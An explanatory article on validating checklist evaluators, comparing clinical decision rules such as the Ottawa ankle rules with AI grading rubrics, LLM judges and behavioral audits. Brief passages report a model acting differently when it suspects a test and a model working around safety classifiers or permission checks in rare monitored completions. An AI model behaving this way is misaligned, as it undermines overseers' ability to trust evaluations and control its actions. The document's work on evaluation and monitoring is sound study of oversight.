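# External validation of checklist-style evaluators, from clinical decision rules to AI oversight

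## What checklist evaluators are and what it means to validate them

A checklist evaluator is a procedure that answers a fixed set of questions about a case and combines the answers into a verdict. Doctors use clinical decision rules, which combine a short list of findings in a stated way to estimate a patient's risk or recommend an action. AI developers use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, often weighted, for grading an AI system's output. A second language model, called the judge, usually applies the rubric. Each question in a clinical rule and each criterion in a rubric is called an item.

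People usually apply a checklist to cases beyond the ones they used to build it. Doctors in Tehran use a rule developed in one Canadian city, and people grade the chatbots of 2026 with a rubric from 2025. External validation tests whether the unchanged evaluator still gives the right verdicts on cases from another place, time or kind of population. Medical researchers have run these tests for decades and have a settled vocabulary for them, most of which also applies to AI rubrics.

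### An ankle rule and a medical rubric

Most people who arrive at an emergency department with a sprained ankle get an X-ray, but fewer than 15% of them have a fracture. The systematic review *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle* (Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues, 2003) reports that this low yield prompted the development of the Ottawa ankle rules in 1992. For the ankle, the clinician checks whether the patient can walk four steps and presses on the back edge and tip of each malleolus, the bony knobs on either side of the joint. For the mid-foot, the clinician uses the same walking check and presses on the navicular and the base of the fifth metatarsal. The exact wording matters. In the version in *Traumatic Ankle Injuries in the Emergency Department*, tenderness counts anywhere along the last six centimetres of the back edge of the fibula or tibia, and trouble walking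 counts only if the patient had it both right after the injury and in the emergency department.

A patient needs an X-ray only if he has at least one of the findings, and a single tender spot is enough, however well he walks. The rule therefore sends many people with intact bones to radiology, which its designers accepted in order to miss almost no fractures. Where nearly everybody got an X-ray before, even a rule that spares a third of patients from one saves a great deal of work.

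HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies the same idea to a looser task, grading a chatbot's answers to health questions. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart, reports that language models generated most of the conversations and that the median conversation has 11 criteria. Ankles are similar enough that the Ottawa rules can use the same questions for every patient. Health questions vary too much for that, so most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation, although 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many.

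Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never zero. Positive points reward something desirable in the answer, and negative points penalise an error or a danger. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows some criteria for a conversation in which a clinician describes a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed and falling blood pressure. "Mentions fluid resuscitation" earns 7 points. Giving a specific dose for the clotting-factor treatment earns 8, and telling the user within the first two sentences to call for help earns 10. An answer that fails to direct the user to emergency help loses 10 points.

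The judge sees the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. For a conversation with *m* criteria the score is then

**score = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ) ÷ (sum of the weights above zero)**

where *w* is a criterion's points and *z* is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The answer about the haemophilia patient mentioned fluids, but it gave no dose and no instruction to call for help. On these four criteria it gets 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12. Had it opened with a call for help, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. That one omission costs 20 points because two criteria cover it. A model's overall result is the mean over all conversations. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out, single conversations may stay below zero, and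 the official protocol confines only the final mean to the range from 0 to 1.

The Ottawa rules fit the same arithmetic if every finding has a weight of 1 and the clinician orders an X-ray when the sum reaches 1. HealthBench has no such threshold, and points for politeness and completeness can offset some of the points lost for a dangerous answer. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of scoring compensatory. Anyone who wants a verdict from a HealthBench score, such as "safe to release", has to choose a threshold first.

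### What developers use rubrics for

Rubrics come from education, where teachers used them to make their marking explicit. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check independently of one another. They find rubrics used in evaluation, training and safety work.

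Benchmarks are the most visible use of checklist evaluators. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the testing and safety document released with the models in September, includes HealthBench results. Researchers also use HealthBench's criteria to grade other material. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, against 41,180 of these criteria without changing HealthBench's judge prompt or settings.

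In training, the rubric score serves as a reward. The model writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Health-SCORE* (2026) builds such rewards for health questions from 29 criteria. A mistake in the rubric then affects what the model learns as well as how its answers are scored.

Developers also audit behaviour this way. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's procedure as it stood in April 2026, describes an investigator model that puts the tested model in simulated situations. The investigator plays the user, invents the results of tool calls, and can rewind a conversation and try again. A separate judge model then scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions covering safety, honesty and other areas. Each tested model goes through 2,300 sessions, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In September 2026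 Anthropic concluded from its audit that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. That ranking assumes the judge is about equally accurate on all three models.

Some of these scores include a cut-off. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the November system card for Mythos 5.2, in which a judge rates transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A rating of 6 or more means that this awareness shaped something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The cut-off serves the same purpose as "one finding is enough" in the ankle rules, and the 43% would change if Anthropic chose a different cut-off.

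### Measuring accuracy

Checking an evaluator requires a reference standard, meaning something better to compare its verdicts with. For ankles that is the X-ray. For a rubric it may be an expert's label, or a flaw that testers planted on purpose. "Positive" means "bad case" from here on: a broken bone, a flawed answer, a transcript with misconduct in it. A positive verdict is an alarm. (Writers on HealthBench often use the word the other way round, for criteria that earn points.)

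The table shows 1,000 invented cases. The evaluator counts findings and attaches a predicted risk to each count.

| Findings | Predicted risk | Cases | Truly bad | Truly good | Bad cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 550 | 10 | 540 | 11 |
| One | 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 | 30 |
| Two or more | 26% | 150 | 60 | 90 | 39 |
| All | | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 80 |

Suppose one finding is enough to flag a case. The evaluator then flags 450 cases, 90 of them bad. Its sensitivity, the share of bad cases that it flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its specificity, the share of good cases that it lets pass, is 540 out of 900, or 60%. The predictive values measure how often each verdict is correct. Of the 450 flagged cases, 20% are bad (the positive predictive value), and of the 550 that pass, 98% are good (the negative predictive value).

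Predictive values depend heavily on how common bad cases are. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 10 of the 1,000 cases are bad, the evaluator flags about 405 cases, of which only 9 are bad. People who monitor deployed models have to look for much rarer events. For example, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

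Raising the alarm threshold to two findings lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 90%. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is zero for an evaluator that does no better than chance. J is 0.5 at both thresholds here, although the lower threshold misses 10 bad cases and the higher one misses 40. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a miss does, which J does not measure.

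The c-statistic doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 90,000 pairs of one bad and one good case. The correctly ranked pairs plus half the ties total 74,250, so the evaluator's c-statistic is 0.825. A coin toss would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

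Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. Its simplest summary is the observed-to-expected ratio. The predicted risks in the table add up to 80 bad cases, but there were 100, so the ratio is 1.25. The shortfall comes entirely from the group with two or more findings. Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every predicted risk would leave the c-statistic at 0.825 but double the ratio.

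A model can have a good observed-to-expected ratio and still be poorly calibrated for some patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) take a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients from one region of a large trial, and test it on the trial's other 38,642 patients. The c-statistic is 0.81, and the observed-to-expected ratio is nearly perfect at 1.01, but a plot of predicted against observed risk shows that the model overestimates risk for patients with a predicted risk above 20%. Their other example, a model of breast cancer recurrence developed on patients in Rotterdam and tested on patients in Germany, has a ratio of 1.27, which means there were about a quarter more recurrences than the model predicted.

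Rubric scores fit this scheme only in part. A HealthBench score of 0.68 is not a probability, so researchers cannot calculate an observed-to-expected ratio until someone links the scores to an outcome. They can more easily check the judge's answers on individual criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians on these criteria about as well as physicians agree with each other.

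### From derivation to external validation

A clinical rule ideally passes through four stages. In derivation, researchers choose the items, weights and threshold, using data or expert opinion. Internal validation tests the rule on fresh cases from the same population, or imitates that by resampling the original data. External validation tests the unchanged rule on other cases. Riley and colleagues insist that the rule stay unchanged, because researchers who refit the model to the new data have built a new model and have not tested the old one. An impact study measures whether using the rule changes what clinicians do and how patients fare.

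External validation can be a mild test or a severe one. In 1999, Amy Justice and colleagues distinguished between reproducibility and transportability. A rule is reproducible if it stays accurate on new patients similar to the original ones, and transportable if it stays accurate in a related but different population. Riley and colleagues write that performance can often be expected to change in a different population, because the findings may predict the outcome more or less strongly there and because the case mix (how severe and how varied the cases are) differs. AI researchers call any such difference between old and new cases distribution shift.

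Researchers also sort external validations by how the new cases differ from the original ones. A temporal validation uses later cases from the same place, and a geographic one uses cases from other hospitals or countries. A domain validation uses a different kind of patient or setting, such as general practice for a tool developed in a hospital.

The Ottawa ankle rules have been tested in nearly all of these ways. *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* (Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani, 2006) was a geographic test on 200 patients at an orthopaedic hospital. The rules caught all 37 fractures, with a specificity of 40.5%. This is a good result, but no misses among 37 fractures is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 8%.

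Bachmann and colleagues pooled far more data, from 27 studies with 15,581 patients. One was the original 1992 study, so the evidence is not entirely external. The rules missed a fracture in 47 patients, which the review reports as 0.3%, a share of all patients rather than of those with fractures. If around 15% of patients had fractures, the rules missed about 2% of fractures, which agrees with the pooled sensitivities of 96.4% to 99.6% in different groups of studies. The reviewers also computed a negative likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clear result in a patient with a fracture divided by the chance of one in a patient without. For the ankle it was 0.08. A patient with a 15% risk of fracture has odds of 15 to 85, and multiplying those odds by 0.08 gives a risk of just under 1.4% after a clear result. Studies with stricter designs gave slightly worse ratios.

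Specificity was much less consistent than sensitivity, ranging from 10% to 79% across studies, and the reviewers declined to pool it. A hospital that adopts the rules can be fairly confident that they will miss few fractures, but it cannot predict from the literature how many X-rays they will avoid. There is less evidence on how the rules perform in new domains, but it is encouraging. The developers designed the rules for adults, yet in six studies of children the negative likelihood ratio was 0.07.

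*Implementation of Ottawa Ankle Rules in University Hospital Emergency Room* (Schiper, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023) measured the rules' impact by comparing three months before and after a Brazilian hospital adopted them. Before adoption, every patient with a sprained ankle had an X-ray; afterwards, 58 out of 85 did. The comparison is too small to tell us much about missed fractures.

AI rubrics are moved to new settings in the same ways, usually with less evidence that they still work there. Grading Google's search summaries with HealthBench criteria is a change of domain. *Does the Citation Matter?* checked its judge on 3,000 graded chat responses from HealthBench's own file. The check therefore supports reproducibility, but it doesn't show whether the judge grades search summaries equally well. A temporal move happens with every model release. HealthBench's physicians graded answers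 from models available by 2025, and a 2026 model may fail in ways that those answers didn't.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of geography directly by comparing two Japanese versions of 79 HealthBench consultations. One was a plain machine translation. The other was an adaptation to Japanese practice, reviewed and corrected by physicians, with Japanese emergency numbers, drugs and blood-pressure guidelines. The team graded 18 models with both versions, and the models ranked in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.817, where 1 means identical order). But among the criteria whose text differed between the versions, 17.7% of the verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded the same thing twice. A developer who looked only at the rankings would have concluded that the translated rubric worked in Japan.

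A rubric's judge is software, and replacing it changes the evaluator even if every criterion stays the same, a complication that the ankle rules largely escape. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation, uses the small model GPT-4o mini as its default judge. On the full set of conversations, it gives GPT-4o a score of 0.32, the same as OpenAI published, but it gives GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.22, where OpenAI reported 0.16. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.16 to 0.10 with the same criteria and weights, though other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed.

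## How the items, the weights and the pass rule are chosen

Medical researchers usually choose a rule's items, weights and threshold using patient data, following standards that date from the late 1990s. People who write rubrics rely mostly on their own judgement or a language model's.

### Deriving a rule from patients

Older people who fall and hit their heads often get a CT scan, and nine in ten of those scans are normal. Dubucs, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Risk stratification for significant acute traumatic intracranial hemorrhage in older adults*, tried to work out who could safely go without a scan. They studied 1,620 patients aged 65 or over who were scanned at five emergency departments in France, Monaco and Slovakia after a ground-level fall. Seventy-two of the patients had a significant bleed inside the skull.

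Physicians filled in a standard form before ordering the scan, so that the result could not influence their answers. The form listed the candidate findings, such as vomiting, confusion and the site of any visible head injury. Researchers take candidates from earlier studies and clinical experience. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, advise prioritising findings that probably cause the outcome, since these may hold up better in other settings. They also warn against using findings that the eventual users won't have. Of 75 prognostic models for multiple sclerosis, 44 included predictors that primary care or ordinary hospitals are unlikely to measure.

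The next step removes findings that observers don't assess consistently. A second physician independently filled in the form for 69 patients, and the team calculated kappa, which is 0 when two observers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. They required a kappa above 0.6, about the same limit that *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* (Hess, Wells and colleagues, 2008) had set for a chest-pain rule. Amnesia had a kappa of 0.41, so they removed it. Because so few patients were assessed twice, kappa is not very informative for rare findings such as seizures, which 15 of the 1,620 patients had and for which kappa was 0.

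Two statistical methods then narrowed the list. Logistic regression estimates how much each finding multiplies the odds of a bleed when the other findings stay the same. It kept eight findings, with multipliers from 1.7 for signs of a fracture at the base of the skull to 10.5 for a focal neurological deficit, such as weakness on one side. Recursive partitioning splits the patients by the finding that best separates those with bleeds from the rest, then repeats this within each group. The researcher looks for branches of the resulting tree that contain no bleeds.

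The team used this to build two rules, each calling for a scan if the patient has any of the listed findings. PIWI 1 uses eight findings. PIWI 2 is for patients who can't say what happened to them, and uses six findings that a physician can establish by examination alone. Both rules caught all 72 bleeds. PIWI 1 would have spared 675 patients a scan (a specificity of 43.6%), and PIWI 2 would have spared 392 (25.3%).

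Other rules keep unequal weights but round them to whole points that a clinician can add up at the bedside. Rounding need not lower the c-statistic much. *A Risk Stratification Scheme for In-Hospital Cardiogenic Shock* turns a regression on seven findings into a score from 0 to 31, and the c-statistic is 0.73 both before and after rounding. Coarser simplification can lower it more. The regression of Dubucs and colleagues had a c-statistic of 0.91, while PIWI 1, which sorts patients into three risk groups, had one of 0.85.

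Designers of such rules usually fix the sensitivity first and accept the specificity that results. Hess and colleagues wanted a rule that was "nearly 100% sensitive" with as few findings as possible, and *Developing a decision instrument to guide abdominal-pelvic imaging of blunt trauma patients* sets the target above 98%. Showing that a rule meets such a target takes many bad cases. If the true sensitivity is *s*, the chance of catching all of *n* bad cases is *s*ⁿ. When a rule does catch them all, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of *s* at which that chance falls to 2.5%, which is 0.025^(1/*n*). For 72 bleeds this gives 95%, so the PIWI rules, which caught all 72, could still miss one bleed in twenty. Hess and colleagues planned for 120 cases, which would give 97%.

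Even that calculation is too favorable to the rules, because it assumes that the researchers fixed them before seeing the patients, but Dubucs and colleagues chose the findings in the rules to catch these particular 72 bleeds.

### Overfitting and optimism

A rule is overfitted when it fits the chance features of its sample as well as the real pattern. Efthimiou and colleagues define optimism as the gap between a model's apparent performance, measured on the data used to build it, and its true performance in the population of interest. The gap tends to be large when researchers estimate many weights from few bad cases. Hess and colleagues counted twelve chest-pain rules that researchers had tested on new patients, and none consistently reached 98% sensitivity.

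Some common ways of choosing items make this worse. One is to test each finding separately and keep the significant ones, which ignores how the findings overlap. Another is stepwise selection, in which software adds or drops findings one at a time according to their statistical significance. Efthimiou and colleagues advise against both methods, which the two emergency-medicine teams used, and recommend penalisation instead. Penalisation shrinks the weights towards zero, which makes the model less sensitive to quirks of the sample.

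Researchers can estimate optimism without collecting new patients by bootstrapping. The procedure runs as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Build the rule on the full sample and measure its performance there. Say the c-statistic is 0.85.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the same patients, putting each one back after drawing, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Repeat the entire derivation on the new sample, including the choice of items. Measure the resulting rule on that sample (0.87) and on the original patients (0.83). The difference of 0.04 is one estimate of the optimism.
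4. Do this at least 100 times, average the differences and subtract the average from the apparent figure. If the average is also 0.04, the corrected c-statistic is 0.81.

The method works because the original patients stand in for the population, and each new sample stands in for a study someone might have run.

Dubucs and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap samples, and correcting for optimism lowered PIWI 1's c-statistic only from 0.85 to 0.84. This correction may be too small. They describe the bootstrap as a test of the final model, and if they did not repeat the selection of findings in each sample, the correction leaves out the optimism that selection creates. It also applies to the c-statistic, not to the sensitivity, which they had tuned the rules to reach. *Development of the AL-O-A Score for Delirium Screening in Acute Internal Medicine* used bootstrapping to test the selection itself,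 repeating it in 200 samples and dropping any item that was selected in fewer than half. But every bootstrap sample comes from the same hospitals, so even a perfect correction can address only reproducibility.

### Whether the weights matter

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people can often do without fitted weights. He proposed picking sensible predictors, putting them on a common scale, getting the direction of each one right, and adding them up. The totals often predict new cases about as well as a regression does.

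Equal weights can work about as well as regression weights, partly because the two can rank people in nearly the same order. If two standardised predictors have a correlation of 0.5, totals using weights of 3 and 1 correlate at 0.96 with totals using equal weights. Even if the predictors are uncorrelated, the totals correlate at 0.89. *Interrogating the validity of cumulative indices of environmental and genetic risk* notes that with three or more predictors, infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well once the researcher accepts a slightly worse fit than the best. Equal weights also avoid the noise that comes from estimating every weight from the sample, as a regression must.

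*Psychological AI* describes a test on 20 forecasting tasks in which weights of +1 and −1 predicted better on average than multiple regression. A medical simulation, *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power*, swapped the weights of the strong and weak risk factors. The swap reduced the statistical power of a trial's subgroup analysis from 82% to 69%, still far above the 37% from using one strong risk factor alone.

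Equal weights should also transfer well to new populations. A fitted weight depends on how strongly a finding predicted the outcome in one population and on how it occurred together with the other findings there, and both may differ elsewhere. With equal weights, only the choice of items and their directions carries over. That choice still depends partly on the original population, since researchers usually choose the items from the same data.

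According to *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, equal weights predict almost as well as regression weights mainly when the sample is no larger than about 200 and the best weights would not differ much anyway. They do badly when one predictor is strong, the others are weak, and all of them are correlated with each other. Suppose one predictor correlates with the outcome at 0.5 and another at 0.1, and the two correlate with each other at 0.5. Their equally weighted sum correlates with the outcome at (0.5 + 0.1) ÷ √(2 + 2 × 0.5), or 0.35, which is lower than the 0.5 for the first predictor alone. *Accuracy gains from conservative forecasting* describes a compromise in which the forecaster moves each fitted weight part of the way towards the average weight, and moves it further when less certain about which predictors matter most.

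Rules like the Ottawa ankle rules and PIWI don't need weights, because any one finding is enough to raise an alarm. Every set of positive weights would give the same verdicts, so how well such a rule performs depends only on which items are on its list.

### Where rubric criteria come from

People who write rubrics rarely have an outcome to fit weights to, so they choose the weights themselves. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a benchmark for AI research assistants in which experienced researchers weighted 931 criteria from 1, for "nice to have", to 3, for a core finding. The paper also fits a regression to teaching assistants' marks for chemistry answers, and for most questions the fitted weights were close to whole numbers. The regression recovers the teaching assistants' marking scheme, but it can't show that the scheme gives credit for the right things.

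Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model write the criteria. The resulting lists are often longer than those experts write. *Rubricon* (2026) compares six generation methods with experts on the ACE benchmark, where the experts wrote an average of 7.4 criteria per task and the generation methods produced between 9.3 and 26.7.

Generated rubrics can also make a judge less accurate. Chen and colleagues cite a result from JudgeBench, a test in which a judge has to pick the better of two answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric and 42.9% of the time with generated ones, which is worse than chance. In the original experiment, reported in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote those rubrics from the question alone. When it saw eight sample answers before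 writing them, its accuracy rose to 66.8%. The same method did not help Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 57.4% without a rubric and 56.0% with one.

Shen and colleagues then refined the criteria by mechanical rules, splitting any criterion that more than two of the sample answers met and discarding duplicates and criteria that favoured a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. GPT-4o's accuracy reached 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with weights that the model chose, and 73.3% with weights that discounted overlapping criteria. Replacing the blind rubrics with the refined criteria raised accuracy by 27 points, and the best weighting added only three more, much as Dawes would have predicted.

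*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-generated rubrics with human-written ones on 1,147 hard pairs of answers. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges did 27 percentage points better with the human rubrics than with the generated ones, although the annotators, like the models, had worked from the instruction alone. The generated rubrics tended to omit unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. They were still better than no rubric in this study, as judges that wrote their own reached about 58%, against 40% to 47% for most judges without one.

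Human-written rubrics do not always perform best. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), they won 28% of their matches against other rubrics, while rubrics pooled from sample research reports won 70%. The researchers developed the pooling method themselves, so the result needs independent replication. Still, like the work of Shen and colleagues, it suggests that looking at real answers before writing criteria is useful.

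A third approach learns the rubric from labelled outputs, and it is the closest to how clinical decision rules are derived. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, take 1,000 pairs of answers in which people preferred one, have a model extract thousands of candidate criteria, and merge these into about 20. An optional step keeps only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scores higher. This removes criteria like length, which differs in many pairs but favours the rejected answer about half the time. Across the datasets and judges they tried, the step raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. Inconsistent labels limit what such methods can achieve. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a rubric generator trained on expert preferences reached 65.7% accuracy on new pairs, but any two experts agreed on only 71.4% of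 them.

### What makes a rubric strict

Most of these experiments only compare two answers to see which is better. A developer who wants a pass or fail verdict also needs to know how many good outputs the rubric rejects. In October 2026, Asgari, Ying and colleagues measured this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. They invented 12 cloud-computing environments with known security problems and prepared six reports on each environment, two correct and four with a single planted flaw each, such as a missed problem or a made-up one. A judge read each report alongside the environment's full inventory and answered a list of yes/no checks. A report passed only if every answer was yes.

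One of the researchers wrote six checks for each environment, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve from the same inventory. Both sets caught every flawed report. The handwritten checks passed 96% to 98% of the correct reports, depending on how the researchers presented the checks to the judge. The generated checks passed 4% to 8%, and about 2% when the researchers used only the first eight checks. Nearly all the wrongful failures came from checks for things the task did not require, such as a recommendation to switch off anonymous access.

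Changing the judge made little difference to the checklist results. Three Claude models passed 96% to 100% of correct reports with the handwritten checklist and 0% to 4% with the generated one. The judge mattered much more when the standard was vague. When the models rated reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities, and only top marks counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. All three judges belong to one model family, so their agreement on specific checks may not extend to judges from other developers.

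The design also favours the handwritten checks, because their author wrote them with the planted problems in mind. When the researchers added 12 reports that left out a real problem outside the planned scenario, the handwritten checks caught none of them.

Labels reduced both kinds of error. Opus revised a shorter generated draft after seeing 36 reports, each marked only "pass" or "fail", from four of the environments. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to as much as 83.3%, and the revised rubric caught all 12 unplanned omissions. On the eight environments without labels, it passed 75% of correct reports. The gap between 83.3% and 75% is the kind of optimism that medical researchers correct for.

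Asgari and colleagues repeated the test on 160 responses from RAGTruth, a public dataset in which human annotators marked whether AI-written answers and summaries were faithful to their sources. Half of the 160 were faithful. The team used a list of generic checks that Opus had ranked by importance.

| Standard | Specificity (faithful responses passed) | Sensitivity (unfaithful responses caught) | Youden's J |
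|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall verdict, no checklist | 80.6% | 88.1% | 0.69 |
| First 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 0.70 |
| First 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 0.52 |
| All 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 0.36 |

Three checks did slightly better than none, and ten did much worse. One check ruled out any inference beyond what the source directly supports. That check alone failed more than half of the faithful answers, because answering from several passages takes some inference and the annotators had accepted such inference. The same experiment had a milder result on SummEdits, a set of human-labelled summaries, where ten checks lowered specificity from 91.1% to 76.7% and raised sensitivity from 76.0% to 83.6%.

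### Combining the answers

An all-must-pass rubric uses the same logic as the ankle rules, but a false alarm rejects good work instead of leading to an unnecessary X-ray. If each of ten checks independently fails 5% of sound outputs, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of sound outputs pass, even though no single check looks faulty. Independence is an assumption, but on the security reports the product of the checks' separate pass rates came within two points of the overall pass rate that Asgari and colleagues observed.

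The chance of exactly one wrongful failure among the ten is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 32%, so allowing one "no" raises the share of sound outputs that pass to about 91%. When the researchers applied "at most one No" to the generated draft, without changing any of the judge's answers, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%.

A pass rule of "at most one No" would let any flawed report that fails only one check pass. In the rubric taught from labels, 24 of the 72 flawed reports failed exactly one check, so this rule would lower sensitivity from 100% to 67%.

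A weighted sum, as in HealthBench, gives the designer finer control over the pass rule. With ten equal weights and a pass mark of 0.9, it is the same rule as "at most one No". With unequal weights, a fabricated finding can be enough to fail a response while a missing detail barely lowers the score, provided the weight on fabrication is too large for the other items to offset. Judges may also weigh items unequally without being told to, when the format lets them. When given the ten RAGTruth checks as a single paragraph to read as a whole, the judge passed 75.0% of faithful responses instead of 41.2%.

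### Crediting and blaming single checks

Under an all-must-pass rule, several checks may fail the same output, so the number of failures per check is a poor measure of how much each check contributes. Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility among the checks using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. The method adds the checks to an empty rubric in random order and records which one changes the verdict.

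Suppose an output fails *k* of the checks. It passes until the first of those *k* joins the rubric, and from then on it fails whatever else joins. Each of the *k* is equally likely to come first, so each gets a share of 1/*k*, and the checks that the output satisfied get nothing. Added up over the flawed outputs, a check's shares are its credit for catches. Added up over the sound ones, they are its blame for false alarms. The researchers illustrate this with four checks and five outputs:

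| Output | Failed checks | Share for each |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed 1 | A | 1 |
| Flawed 2 | A, B | 1/2 |
| Flawed 3 | B, C, D | 1/3 |
| Sound 1 | D | 1 (blame) |
| Sound 2 | none | |

Check A has a credit of 1.5, and deleting it would let the first flawed output pass. D has a credit of 1/3 and a blame of 1. Deleting D would lose no catches, because B and C also fail the third flawed output, and it would let the sound one pass. Deleting B or C would also lose no catches, but the shares need recomputing after every deletion, because without both of them D would be the only check to catch the third flawed output.

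In the generated draft for the security reports, 92 checks together caused 34 of 36 correct reports to fail, while the 72 handwritten checks caused one to fail. A credit of zero is harder to interpret, because the check may be useless or the labelled outputs may have contained no example of the flaw it is meant to detect.

### Why accuracy can hide a useless rubric

People who test judges often do it by planting flaws, so most of their test outputs are bad. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, then depends mainly on sensitivity:

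**accuracy = (share flawed × sensitivity) + (share sound × specificity)**

The generated draft caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. The handwritten checks caught 83.3% of flawed reports on the larger set that included the unplanned omissions, and passed 97.2% of correct ones. On a test set that is 90% flawed, the draft's accuracy is 89% and the handwritten checks' is 85%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick the draft, even though it rejects nearly every report. On a set with equal numbers of flawed and correct reports, the draft scores 52% and the handwritten checks 90%.

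Accuracy can also mislead in medicine, but usually in the other direction, because most patients are healthy. Among the older people who had fallen, a physician who predicted that nobody had a bleed would have been correct for 95.6% of them. PIWI 1, which caught every bleed, was correct for 46%. Youden's J does not depend on how common bad cases are, and it ranks these evaluators more sensibly: 0.81 for the handwritten checks, 0.44 for PIWI 1, 0.04 for the generated draft and zero for the physician who never predicts a bleed.

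## How the items are read, and what the verdict is checked against

Two hospitals can use the same rule and get different results because their doctors answer its questions differently. A validation study can also go wrong because the X-rays or expert labels used to check the verdicts contain errors.

### Whether two observers agree

Suppose two doctors examine the same 100 patients for tenderness. Both find it in 20 patients, neither finds it in 60, and each finds it in 10 patients where the other does not. They agree on 80% of patients, but some of that agreement is luck. Each doctor answers "yes" for 30% of patients, so two doctors guessing at that rate would both say "yes" for 9% and both say "no" for 49%, which makes 58% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the doctors fill:

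**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

The chance-corrected agreement is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. By a common convention, set out in *Post-mortem urine dipstick analysis for hyperglycemia and ketoacidosis*, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and those from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

Kappa can be very low for rare findings even when raw agreement is high. If two doctors each find tenderness in 10 of 100 patients, but never in the same ones, they agree on 80% of patients. The agreement expected by chance is 82%, so kappa is −0.11. In *Indirect CT venography of the lower extremities*, agreement between two raters was nearly always above 80%, but kappas for some scan timings were between −0.52 and 0.35 because few of the scans were inadequate. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the frequency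 of the finding.

Items that ask for an overall judgement are particularly hard to answer consistently. The Wells score estimates how likely a patient is to have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. It gives three points if the doctor thinks an embolism is more likely than any other diagnosis. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a kappa of 0.50 for this item and kappas of 0.38 and 0.47 for the whole score. Researchers working from medical records may be unable to answer the question at all. The reviewers in *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria* gave every patient the three points, which has the same effect as deleting the item and lowering the threshold by three points.

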